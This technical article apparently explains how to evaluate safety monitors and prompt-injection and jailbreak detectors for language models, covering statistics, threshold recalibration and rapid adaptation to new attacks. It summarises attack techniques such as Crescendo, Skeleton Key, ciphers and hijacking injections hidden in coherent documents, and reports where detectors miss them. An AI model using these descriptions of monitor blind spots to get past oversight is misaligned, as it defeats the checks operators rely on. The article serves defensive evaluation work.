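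The baseline that scores text by its improbability shows the opposite pattern. Its average AUROC on Llama 2 was 0.574, and at a 1% budget it caught 17% of attacks on average but every SAA attack. The four internal detectors caught no SAA attacks at that budget. An operator who looked only at averages would discard the one detector that caught them.

The same breakdown is useful for subject matter and for disguised text. Shire and Kim tested a second fine-tuned model, DistilBERT, on injections written in the vocabulary of four fields. It caught at least 99% of those about medicine, law and finance but only 43.5% of those about computer code. It wrongly flagged only 3% of harmless code but about 25% of harmless legal text, although the legal figure varied widely between training runs. A single score for "changed domains" would have combined the missed attacks in code with the false positives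 in legal text.

Shire and Kim tested detection of disguised text on 405 attacks with altered characters, such as look-alike letters from other alphabets. Both fine-tuned models caught about 99% of them, but their training data contained the same kinds of alteration. The result is good for known disguises but is little evidence of how the models would handle a new one.

With agent transcripts, the evaluator also has to decide before the test what counts as a catch. The monitor that judged intent flagged 95.6% of decomposition transcripts at a 10% budget, but its first flag fell within the harmful part of the attack in only 16.6%. Most of its other flags came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm. If a flag anywhere in the transcript counts as a catch, such a monitor looks excellent, but an operator who wants to interrupt agents only when something has gone wrong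 would find it hard to use.

### When a tie is only a lack of data

Suppose a monitor catches 90 of 100 attacks. The most familiar error bar assumes that the estimate follows a normal distribution, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this with fewer than a few hundred data points. The Wilson interval is more reliable for small samples. It is one of the methods in a free software package that Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, built for comparing language models. If the monitor catches a share p of n attacks, the interval runs between the two values of

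(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 90 out of 100, this gives about 83% to 94%.

Two monitors that each catch 90 of 100 attacks may therefore be quite different. One might catch 86% of such attacks in the long run and the other 93%. To find out how many attacks it takes to tell two detection rates p₁ and p₂ apart, the evaluator can use

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

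Here 1.96 sets the chance of reporting a difference when there is none at 5%, and 0.84 sets the chance of finding a real difference (the power) at 80%. Distinguishing a 90% detection rate from a 92% rate takes about 3,200 attacks per monitor, and few attack families have that many examples.

The evaluator can often use fewer attacks by running both monitors on the same ones, because only the attacks on which the monitors disagree help show which is better. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the sample-size calculation for such paired comparisons. If 3% of the attacks are caught only by the better monitor and 1% only by the other, which gives the same two-point difference, about 780 attacks are enough.

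Failing to find a difference between two monitors doesn't show that they perform similarly. To show that, the evaluator should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. If the margin is three percentage points and each monitor catches exactly 90% of a separate set of attacks, each set must contain about 770 attacks for the interval to fit. With 100 attacks per set, the interval extends about eight points on either side of zero.

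These figures assume that the attacks are independent, and they often aren't. The 500 SAA prompts that Tehabsim and colleagues took from an earlier release all made the same underlying request with different suffixes, so they built another set with 850 distinct requests. As a rough guide, if each request appears in m versions and the results for those versions have a correlation of r, then n attacks are worth only

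n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. A hundred attacks made from ten requests, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 18. If the monitor catches 90 of them, the interval widens to about 69% to 97%. Chandrahas's package handles this by resampling whole groups of related items.

Testing many families also makes false positives more likely. If two monitors are equally good on twelve families and the evaluator runs a separate test on each at the 5% level, there is a 46% chance that at least one family will show a "significant" difference. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Chandrahas applied such a correction to published scores of nine language models on a test of 14,042 questions and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. He had only the total scores, so he could not run a paired comparison,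 which might have confirmed more of the gaps.

Confidence intervals of this kind apply to one build of a monitor and leave out random variation between builds. When Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test attacks fixed and redrew only MTK's reference prompts, its detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. Its average AUROC varied much less between runs with different random seeds. The seeds in MTK's public release gave the highest average AUROC of about 50 runs on three of the chat models and the second highest on the fourth. An evaluator who can rebuild a monitor should do so several times and report the spread of results.

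### Scores near 100%

As detection rates approach 100%, a benchmark becomes less able to separate good monitors from better ones. In each row below, the second monitor misses half as many attacks as the first. The last column uses the formula above with 80% power.

| Detection rates | Miss rates | Attacks needed per monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | 20% and 10% | about 200 |
| 90% and 95% | 10% and 5% | about 430 |
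| 98% and 99% | 2% and 1% | about 2,300 |
| 99% and 99.5% | 1% and 0.5% | about 4,700 |

Halving the miss rate matters as much to an operator in the last row as in the first, since half as many attacks get through in both cases, but demonstrating the improvement in the last row takes more than twenty times as many test attacks. A perfect score on a small set is also weak evidence. If a monitor catches 100 out of 100 attacks, the Wilson interval still extends down to 96%.

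Labeling mistakes also start to matter at this level. Shire and Kim checked 200 of their hard harmless prompts and decided that three of them (1.5%) were not clearly harmless. A monitor that flagged only prompts like those would already have exceeded a 1% budget.

Monitors with near-perfect scores on one test can still differ on another. DeBERTa and DistilBERT had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.997 on Shire and Kim's main test, but their F1 scores on the four specialist fields were 0.96 and 0.89. When a benchmark is saturated, an evaluator can allow fewer false positives or add harder attacks. The harder attacks shouldn't be ones selected because one of the monitors being compared missed them, since that monitor would then do badly by construction.

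### Keeping some families unseen

The adaptation test needs attack families that are new to the monitor. The evaluator should choose them before the first run and keep them out of training data, reference examples, prompts and design decisions.

The evaluator has to divide the attacks by technique. If they set aside a random fifth of the attacks instead, nearly every family will appear on both sides of the split. Variants of a single attack also have to stay together. Shire and Kim put every paraphrase and disguised version of an example in the same part of the data as the original, because a detector can otherwise score well on the test by recognising near-copies of its training examples.

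Giving a detector a few examples similar to an attack family can greatly change its score on that family. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with prompts that resembled SAA attacks but did not appear in the test. On Llama 3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4%. These results measure adaptation. If a developer made such a change before the benchmark and didn't mention it, a reader would mistake the 100% on Llama 3 for the detector's ability to catch an unfamiliar attack.

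An evaluator may be unable to find out what a commercial monitor was trained on, so widely published jailbreaks are a poor choice for the withheld families. Attacks that appeared after the monitor's release are better. Each withheld family should also be large enough to supply some examples for the update and many more for the test that follows.

### What a detection score supports

Even a careful test measures a monitor's performance only on the attacks the evaluator used. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026), Griffin, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23%, depending on how they produced the test attacks. The 0.2% figure appears in a news report, Faisal's *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (2026).

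The score also covers only the monitor, which is often one part of a longer process. Later filters can discard a transcript after the monitor flags it. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks by AI agents but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer.

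A well-supported claim might read: "With a threshold that flagged 1.1% of 5,000 harmless requests from last month's traffic, the monitor caught 90 of 100 role-play jailbreaks (95% interval, 83% to 94%)." This claim covers a known family of attacks and includes a measured false-positive rate, and the operator can rely on it as long as the attacks and the traffic stay much the same.

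## Finding out whether a new threshold is enough

When the attacks or the traffic change and a monitor starts to miss attacks, recalibrating its threshold is the easiest fix, but it can't help if the monitor gives the new attacks the same scores as harmless traffic. The operator can check for this before trying a harder fix.

### Three detection rates

The diagnosis consists of measuring the detection rate on the new attacks three times:

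1. With the old threshold, noting how much recent harmless traffic the monitor now flags.
2. With a new threshold, set on recent harmless traffic so that the monitor uses as much of the false-positive budget as it can without exceeding it.
3. After refitting the monitor on examples of the new attack and setting its threshold again for the same budget. None of those examples may appear in the test.

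If detection rises with the new threshold, the old one was in the wrong place. Any further rise after refitting comes from an ability the shipped monitor lacked, which is to score these attacks above harmless traffic. The detection rate after refitting depends on the update procedure and the number of examples, and the effects of both need separate testing.

The invented monitor from earlier, which flags any text that scores above 2.33 for blatant wording, shows how the three rates can differ. Harmless texts score 0 on average, and the old attacks score 3.6. In the first row below, the attacks are ciphered requests. The other two rows use the old, blatant attacks. In the second row, a new translation step tones down everybody's wording, which lowers all scores by 1. In the third, the service moves into a market of security researchers, whose harmless questions score 1 point higher.

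| What changed | False positives, old threshold | Detection, old threshold | Detection, new threshold | Detection after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ciphered attacks | 1% | 9% | 9% | 85% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.04% | 61% | 90% | 90% |
| Harmless scores rise by 1 | 9% | 90% | 61% | 61% |

When all scores fall, the monitor ranks attacks and harmless text as before, and a threshold of 1.33 restores the original performance. When only the harmless scores rise, the old threshold still catches 90% of attacks but flags nine times as much harmless traffic as the budget allows. Raising the threshold to meet the budget lowers detection to 61%, and refitting the monitor doesn't help because its other feature carries no information about these attacks.

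A new threshold compensates for scores that have moved along the scale, but not for score distributions that overlap more than before. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) makes the same distinction for laser-based object detection.

### Why a new attack alone doesn't move the threshold

At a fixed budget, harmless traffic alone determines the threshold. If that traffic hasn't changed and the old threshold already used the whole budget, the new threshold is the same as the old one, no matter how poorly the monitor detects the new attack. This is why the first row of the table shows 9% twice.

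The operator can still lower the threshold to detect more attacks, but this also causes more false alarms. The size of this tradeoff varies a great deal. With a false-positive budget of 5%, the invented monitor would still miss about three quarters of the ciphered requests. In one test by Tehabsim and colleagues, two extra percentage points of false positives were enough to catch every SAA attack. In both cases the operator has changed the budget, and a report should give the false-positive rates before and after the change so that readers don't mistake it for an improvement in the monitor.

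A threshold can be wrong even if the budget hasn't changed. The harmless traffic may have changed, or the attack may have arrived in a different kind of content, such as documents instead of chat messages, where harmless examples also score differently. Someone may have changed the monitor without setting its threshold again. Or the threshold may never have been based on the budget, which is common when a developer ships a default such as 0.5.

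### Setting the threshold from harmless scores

A method called conformal prediction gives a simple rule for setting the new threshold. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, used it for a detector of manipulated images. Collect n harmless examples that played no part in building the monitor, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and use the score with rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

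as the threshold, where a is the false-positive budget and the brackets mean rounding up. The monitor flags anything that scores above it.

With 999 examples and a budget of 1%, k is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so nine of the sample scores lie above the threshold. A new harmless example is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,000 positions before, between and after the 999 sorted scores. Ten of those positions are above the 990th score, so the chance of a false positive is 10 in 1,000, or 1%, and ties can only lower it.

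A 1% budget requires a sample of at least 99 examples. With 99, the rank is 100 × 0.99 = 99, which is the highest score in the sample. With 98, the formula gives 98.01, which rounds up to 99. The sample has no 99th score, so the rule sets the threshold at infinity and the monitor flags nothing. In general, for a budget a, the sample size n must be at least 1/a − 1, which is 19 for a 5% budget and 999 for 0.1%.

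The rule is slightly stricter than letting the monitor flag 1% of the sample. With 200 examples, it sets the threshold at the second-highest score instead of the third-highest, which lowers the average false-positive rate from 1.5% to 1.0%.

These are averages over all the samples the operator might have drawn, so the rule doesn't make a small sample reliable. With 99 examples and no tied scores, the true false-positive rate exceeds 1% more than a third of the time. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to email classifiers in *ConformalGuard* and recommended at least 1,000 examples.

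A monitor with few distinct scores may be unable to use its full budget. Bista and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing, and it gave only ten different answers across the collection. The conformal threshold for a 1% budget caught 56.4% of the unwanted emails and flagged 0.1% of the legitimate ones. A lower threshold caught 88.7% but exceeded the budget by flagging 1.5% of the legitimate ones. Averaging several answers per email produces more distinct scores. When the researchers let the answers vary at random, detection at the 1% budget was 28.5% with one answer per email and 73.2% with the average of three. Averaging three answers requires no training, but it takes three model calls per email instead of one.

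### When the harmless sample goes out of date

The conformal guarantee assumes that future harmless traffic is exchangeable with the sample, meaning that shuffling the old and new examples together would make no statistical difference. If this stops being true, no formula for choosing the threshold can restore the guarantee.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a test of a text-similarity guardrail for AI agents. The researchers chose thresholds that flagged none of 192 harmless replies from each of two models. After they changed the request templates and source formats, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's. Chance alone would rarely push the rate above 2%. For the first model, the stricter threshold had also cut detections from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19, and the operator would still have exceeded the budget for false alarms.

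A monitor can still rank inputs well after a change of domain. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested an activation probe on 20 subject domains, setting it up on each domain in turn and testing it on the others. The average AUROC barely changed, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. But a threshold set for 5% false positives in one domain gave a median of 7% in the others, and more than 26% in the worst twentieth of cases. That probe needs a new threshold for each domain, but it may not need retraining.

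Fresh harmless examples are enough to correct the false-positive rate. Yun and colleagues recalibrated their detector after five severe changes to the harmless images, and its false-positive rate returned to between 4.5% and 5.4%, against a budget of 5%. This step uses no attacks, so an operator can repeat it on a schedule or automatically on live traffic. Automatic updates bring risks that only a test on data in time order can reveal. Whether the monitor still catches enough attacks at the corrected threshold must be measured separately.

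### Injection detectors that a new threshold did not repair

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured detection with old and new thresholds for three publicly released detectors of prompt injection. One was ProtectAI-v2, and the other two were versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of 399 harmless prompts, then froze it and ran the detectors on five test sets, which the study calls shifts:

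- 263 direct injections from the same collection as the harmless prompts
- 396 jailbreaks
- 60 "harmful" indirect injections, which add a scam or misinformation to an email or a table
- 150 "hijack" indirect injections, which tell the model to do something that sounds innocent, such as translating its answer or writing it in cipher
- 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections

Biswas also tested a judge, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answered whether each text contained an injection. Its score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". These are the results with the frozen thresholds:

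| | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections missed | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% | 31.2% |
| Jailbreaks missed | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Harmful indirect injections missed | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% | 46.7% |
| Hijack indirect injections missed | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 80.5% |
| Harmless documents flagged | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
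| Harmless prompts with trigger words flagged | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% | 2.9% |

The harmless traffic in this experiment changed along with the attacks. Indirect injections sit inside documents, so the matching harmless examples are documents too, and ProtectAI-v2 flagged almost 40% of them. Its detection rates for indirect injections were 35% and 31%, which is worse than if it had flagged documents at random at the same rate.

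Biswas then set new thresholds that flagged 1% of the harmless documents. ProtectAI-v2's threshold rose from 0.028 to the top of the scale, and it then caught only one of 60 harmful injections and one of 150 hijacks, for miss rates of 98.3% and 99.3%. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed 68.3% of the harmful injections and 96.0% of the hijacks, and the smaller one missed every hijack. All these miss rates were higher than before because the old thresholds had flagged far more than 1% of the harmless documents.

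Further experiments suggest why ProtectAI-v2 failed. Biswas surrounded innocently worded instructions with 600 characters of text. The average score was 0.600 when the text was meaningless padding and 0.007 when it was a coherent document. The coherent document hid the instruction from the detector, and no threshold can recover a signal that is missing from the score. Biswas didn't retrain any of the detectors, so the third rate is unknown. The study shows that a new threshold was not enough for these detectors at this budget, but it doesn't show whether refitting would have been enough.

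The judge missed 80.5% of hijacks with its old threshold, but its scores still separated hijacks from harmless documents fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.909 compared with 0.424 for ProtectAI-v2. It also flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, well below the false-positive rate it was allowed. Biswas concludes that only the threshold was wrong.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because Biswas doesn't report the judge's miss rate at a new threshold. The published figures are compatible with a detection rate anywhere from about 20% to 92% at 1% false positives. In the same study, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had an AUROC of 0.894 on harmful injections and still missed 68.3% of them after the threshold was corrected. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, found an even larger discrepancy on 47,611 examples from four prompt-injection benchmarks. Their judge,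 GPT-5.5, had an AUROC of 0.897 but caught only 8.4% of attacks at 1% false positives. A new threshold would certainly have helped Biswas's judge somewhat, but only measuring the miss rate at that threshold could show whether it would have been enough.

A new threshold can be enough if missed attacks score higher than harmless text, even if both scores are tiny. The study's title refers to its finding that all four monitors gave the attacks they missed scores very close to zero, as if the text were certainly safe. This was partly unavoidable, since the detectors' thresholds were themselves between 0.004 and 0.028. The judge's misses scored closest to zero, yet it ranked hijacks better than any of the detectors.

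### Image detectors with budget to spare

Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026) got much better results by moving a threshold in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*. They tested nine detectors of AI-generated images on pictures from generators absent from the detectors' training data, and the detectors tended to misclassify these pictures as real photographs. They kept each detector's weights fixed and shifted its threshold by a single number, which they chose using 100 images from the new test set.

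On a benchmark of eight generators, this raised the average accuracy of a detector called RINE from 81.8% to 97.9%. For images from GLIDE, one of the eight, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 97.3%.

If the real photographs stayed the same and only the fakes changed, as the researchers assume, then by the argument above a new threshold should not have helped within the same budget. It helped because RINE's default threshold had never been set for a budget. Half the test images are real, so RINE's accuracy of 99.97% on the generator it was trained on means that it flagged at most 0.06% of the real ones. If it flagged equally few real images in the GLIDE test, it caught only about 6.5% of the fakes. After the adjustment, its false-positive and miss rates added up to 5.3 percentage points. The GLIDE images had been scoring above nearly all the real photographs but below a threshold that was much too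 strict. Setting the threshold for a 1% budget at the start would probably have caught many of them without any adjustment.

This is why a new threshold was enough for RINE but not for ProtectAI-v2. RINE still ranked the new fakes above the real images, and its false-positive rate was far below the allowed limit. ProtectAI-v2 ranked many harmless documents above the attacks, and its false-positive rate was already forty times the limit.

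The method failed where the scores overlapped. An older detector, CNNSpot, was about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, on images from a generator called BigGAN both before and after the adjustment. On Chameleon, a collection of fakes that people had mistaken for photographs, all nine detectors were between 57% and 63% accurate before the adjustment and between 59% and 67% afterwards.

The results don't transfer directly to monitors with a fixed budget. The researchers chose thresholds to minimise the sum of the two error rates, so some of the extra accuracy may have come from accepting more false positives. They also offer a version that needs no labels and essentially puts the threshold at the average score. It did almost as well for RINE, and it makes sense when half the images are fake. In ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare, the average score is in the middle of the scores for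 harmless examples, so this threshold could flag around half of those examples.

### Rescaling the scores of language-model judges

Recalibration can also mean rescaling a monitor's scores so that they work as probabilities. If a judge gives many answers a score of 0.8, about 80% of them should be correct. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a rescaling learned in one domain works in another. Their 13 judges estimated the probability that answers were correct across eight domains, including arithmetic, computer code and summaries. The full audit covers 1,176 transfers, each taking one judge from one domain to another.

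The table gives the share of the main experiment's 448 transfers in which rescaling made the probabilities less accurate than the judge's original scores. Temperature scaling adjusts one number, which makes all the scores more or less extreme. Platt scaling also adjusts a second number, which moves all the scores up or down.

| Method | Fitted on another domain | Fitted on 16 examples from the new domain |
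|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |

The abstract compares the 9% with the 34%, but those figures differ in both the method and the source of the examples. Sixteen local examples helped Platt scaling a lot. For temperature scaling, which is simpler, the improvement from 13% to 9% is well within the uncertainty, and even examples from elsewhere were fairly safe to use. The judges assessed answers rather than attacks, so the exact rates may not apply to monitors.

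Rescaling of this kind can't improve detection at a fixed budget. Afrin and Shihab prove that any strictly increasing adjustment leaves AUROC unchanged, because it preserves the order of the scores. For the same reason, the monitor flags exactly the same examples as before once the operator resets the threshold to match. When Lan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the larger Prompt-Guard-2, its probabilities became much more accurate, but it missed the same 39,119 attacks.

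Rescaling the scores without changing the threshold can make decisions worse. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a system accepted every answer that scored at least 0.5 and declined to decide on the rest, with a fixed penalty for each. Platt scaling, fitted on the other domains, pushed many scores below 0.5. The system then accepted 37% of answers instead of 74%, and the average penalty for its decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728. An operator who uses scores only to decide what to flag can skip the rescaling and set the threshold directly on harmless traffic.

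## Testing how much a monitor learns from a few examples

When a new threshold isn't enough, the operator has to refit or retrain the monitor, which requires examples of the new attack. In the first days after an attack appears, the operator may have only one or two. Peng and colleagues designed RapidResponseBench in November 2024 to test this situation. The evaluator updates a defence using a handful of attacks, then measures how many further attacks of the same kind still succeed.

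### Running the test

The version below works for any monitor and update procedure. The number of new attacks the procedure gets to use is k.

1. Set aside whole attack families that are new to the monitor and to the people who designed the update procedure. Divide each family into a pool of examples and a test set, and prepare altered variants of the attack as a separate test.
2. Test the shipped monitor on the family's test set, on the variants and on fresh harmless traffic. These are the results for k = 0.
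3. Draw k examples at random from one family's pool and run the update procedure.
4. Set the threshold again on harmless traffic, for the same false-positive budget.
5. Repeat the measurements from step 2 on the updated monitor.
6. Restore the shipped monitor, then repeat steps 3 to 5 with other draws, other values of k and other families.

Holding out whole families has a precedent in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), which tested classifiers on one jailbreak type at a time after removing every example of that type from the training data. The paper could use only five types because the rest had too few examples.

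The pool and the test set shouldn't share underlying requests. Otherwise, a monitor that has seen a disguised request for ransomware may catch the next one by recognizing the ransomware rather than the disguise. Peng and colleagues built their examples, test attacks and variants from three separate sets of 100 harmful requests.

The tests used 1, 5 and 25 examples per family, a sensible range for most operators. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports that staff at the security company Sangfor collect at least 30 examples of a new jailbreak technique before they update the company's guardrail. The results for one example matter more to an operator who expects to respond within hours.

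The evaluator should count only observed attacks in k. Many update procedures generate hundreds of artificial attacks from each observed one and mix in thousands of harmless prompts. The evaluator should report the numbers of artificial attacks and harmless prompts separately.

A control run is also worthwhile, because fine-tuning on an operator's harmless traffic can improve a monitor even if the training data contains no new attacks. The monitor learns what ordinary requests look like on that service. For the control, the evaluator can repeat the procedure with old attacks in place of the new ones, then attribute only the improvement beyond the control's to the new examples.

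### Reading an adaptation curve

An adaptation curve plots the detection rate on the new family against k. The invented figures below are for two monitors, P and Q, at the same false-positive rate.

| Examples (k) | P, family | P, variants | Q, family | Q, variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 30% | 15% |
| 5 | 75% | 62% | 75% | 35% |
| 25 | 85% | 74% | 97% | 55% |

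P learns more than Q from one example but less from 25, so which monitor ranks higher depends on the measure used to summarise the curves.

The number of examples needed to reach a target is the smallest tested k at which the detection rate is at least the target. For a target of 60%, P needs one example and Q needs five. For a target of 90%, Q needs 25 and P doesn't reach it at any tested k, so the evaluator should report P's result as "more than 25". Leaving such cases out of an average would make a monitor appear to need fewer examples than it does. The evaluator should set the target before the test, based on the operator's needs.

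The area under the curve combines all values of k. Let D(k) be the detection rate after k examples. Between two neighbouring tested values, k₁ and k₂, the area is

(x₂ − x₁) × [D(k₁) + D(k₂)] / 2

where x is the position on the horizontal axis. The evaluator adds up these pieces and divides by the total width, which gives an average detection rate. If x is simply k, the result is 76% for P and 78% for Q. If x is log₂(k + 1), so that each doubling of k + 1 takes up equal space, P gets 66% and Q gets 61%. The order changes because the stretch from 5 to 25 examples makes up 80% of the ordinary axis but only 45% of the logarithmic one. The logarithmic axis suits an operator who cares most about the first few examples. Either way, an area means little without its axis and its range of k.

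The gap between the family and its variants is D(k) − V(k), where V(k) is the detection rate on the variants. After 25 examples, the gap is 11 points for P and 42 for Q. A large gap suggests that the monitor has learned details of the examples that an attacker can easily change. But a monitor that catches only 5% of both has no gap, so reports should always give both rates with the gap.

Real monitors rarely start level. To correct for this, the evaluator can compute the share of the original misses that the update fixed:

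[D(k) − D(0)] / [1 − D(0)]

A monitor that goes from catching 60% of attacks to catching 80% has halved its misses, and so has one that goes from 10% to 55%. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the attacks a strong monitor still misses may be the hardest ones.

All these numbers depend on how the evaluator makes the test attacks. According to the AI Security Institute's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), showing that synthetic attacks by AI agents represent real ones is an unsolved problem. Evaluators can at least measure how much the results depend on the method by generating the variants in several ways.

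### Repeating the draws

A monitor given one example of an attack may learn most of what it needs if the example is typical, and almost nothing if it is unusual. If the detection rate after one example has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between random draws of the example, the average of ten draws has a standard error of 15/√10, or about 4.7 points. Two monitors being compared should receive the same draws, so that neither gets more useful examples by chance.

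The operator will get only one draw of examples when a real attack arrives, so the evaluator should report the result from a bad draw, such as the second worst of ten, along with the average. Random draws may also overstate how well the monitor will learn, because they cover the whole attack family, while the first examples of a real attack often come from a single attacker and closely resemble each other. The evaluator could estimate the size of this effect with a few extra runs in which all k examples share a template.

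More draws don't make up for having few families. Suppose the evaluator tests two monitors on eight families. One leads by an average of 12 points, and its lead has a standard deviation of 20 points across families. The 95% interval for the average lead on families like these runs from about −5 to 29 points. Most of that uncertainty would remain even with a thousand draws per family, because it comes from real differences between the families.

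### What RapidResponseBench found

Peng and colleagues tested six jailbreak families, each with an altered variant.

| Family | Technique | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request until it works | Adds translated words, misspellings and random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also tells the model how to begin its reply |
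| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several messages | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Uses a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes | Uses Morse code |

One guard model, Llama Guard 2, screened prompts for the protected models GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The researchers compared five ways of responding to new attacks. The first three were fine-tuning the guard, showing it the most similar stored attacks, and refitting a logistic regression. In the fourth, a language model wrote regular expressions, text patterns that block any prompt containing a match. In the fifth, a language model wrote short reminders of the protected model's principles, and the system added one to each incoming prompt. This method flags nothing, so it is an alternative to updating a monitor.

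The benchmark measures attack success, not detection. An attack succeeds only if it gets past the guard and the protected model then gives a harmful answer. The attack success rate can be lower than the guard's miss rate because the protected model refuses some requests that the guard misses.

Fine-tuning worked best. With one observed example per family, it cut attack success by an average of 99.6% on the original families and 93.6% on the variants. This left 0.4% of the initial attack success on the original families and 6.4% on the variants, about sixteen times as much.

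The 240-fold figure is less precise than it looks. The main test used 100 requests per attack family, for a total of about 1,700 attacks across the three models. This excludes many-shot attacks on GPT-4o, which the researchers left out because they had never succeeded. Even if every attack had worked at first, a 240-fold cut would leave only about seven successes, and three more would have made it a 170-fold cut. Peng and colleagues also don't report repeating the test with different sets of examples, so it's unclear how much the result depended on the ones they used.

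Regular expressions also cut attack success on the original families more than 15-fold after one example, but they did much worse on the variants. A pattern that matches a harmful request inside a half-finished program won't match the same request inside a paragraph. The logistic regression also did much worse on the variants, while the two methods that used the guard model declined less. An evaluator who tested only fresh attacks from the same families would have rated regular expressions far too highly.

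All five methods relied on artificial training examples. For each family, Llama 3.1 70B summarised the strategy of an observed attack and applied it to other harmful requests, producing 1,000 attempts in total. To measure how much these examples helped, the researchers varied their number from zero to 1,000. When they generated fewer, they repeated existing attacks to keep the training set the same size, so the comparison measures the benefit of varied examples separately from that of more training.

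Without any generated examples, average attack success across all families and variants was 12% with fine-tuning, and the added reminders did better than fine-tuning or regular expressions. With 1,000 attempts per family, fine-tuning did best, at about 1.3%. Attack success roughly halved for regular expressions and the logistic regression but hardly fell for the reminders. An operator who can't generate training examples might therefore choose a different procedure from one who can.

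The quality of the generator mattered less. Replacing the weakest generator (8 billion parameters) with the strongest (405 billion) cut attack success after fine-tuning by about 40%, though not every step up in capability helped. The difference was small for the other methods. Many of the generated attacks weren't faithful copies. In one, a request for bomb-making instructions became a request for a device that gives a warning signal.

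Two features of the design probably inflate the results. The researchers revealed examples of all six families at once, so "one example" means one from each family, plus up to 6,000 artificial attacks. Some variants also use techniques from other families. The PAIR variant adds translations, misspellings and random characters, which ReNeLLM already uses, and the Crescendo variant encodes its messages, much as the cipher attacks do. The fine-tuned guard may have recognised these changes from its training on other families. Revealing one family at a time, as in step 3 above, avoids the problem.

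The harmless prompts raise a similar issue. Both the training and test prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot queries. The researchers set the fine-tuned guard's threshold on the training set, but false refusals still rose slightly in the test. Peng and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 2 had probably not seen WildChat before, so fine-tuning may have helped partly by teaching it what WildChat looks like. The control run described earlier would measure how much this contributed.

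### Rapid response at AI companies

Anthropic has applied the method to attacks by people. Its 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, which are meant to prevent the use of its models for chemical, biological and similar weapons, describes a test using about 16,000 prompts from exercises in which outsiders tried to break its classifiers. Anthropic split the prompts into an earlier and a later half, generated variations on the earlier attacks, and trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

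If the halves were equal in size, 0.53% is about 42 successful prompts, so this twentyfold cut has a firmer statistical basis than the 240-fold one. But the update drew on thousands of observed attacks, so the result doesn't measure learning from a few examples. Splitting by date also doesn't hold out attack families, and participants may have used the same techniques in both halves. False positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of advanced biology questions, which Anthropic expects could be largely corrected by adding more harmless biology examples to the training data.

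OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a "rapid response loop" for the company's browser agent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find prompt injections that work against the agent. When this model finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and uses records of the attack to improve its monitoring. The company hopes to find attacks before outsiders do, which would give it examples before it needs them. The post doesn't give detection rates before and after an update, so it is evidence that OpenAI uses rapid response, but not of how well its monitors learn.

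Anthropic's figure of over 99% for Claude Fable 5's new classifier is a single point on an adaptation curve. To compare it with another monitor's result, a reader would also need the number of examples, the detection rate before the update, and the detection rate on variants.

### One update procedure on three guards

RapidResponseBench compares procedures on a single guard, so it can't show whether some monitors learn faster than others. AdaptiveGuard comes closer to showing this, because Yang and colleagues applied the same LoRA updates to their own GPT-2 guard and to the 1B and 8B versions of Llama Guard 3.

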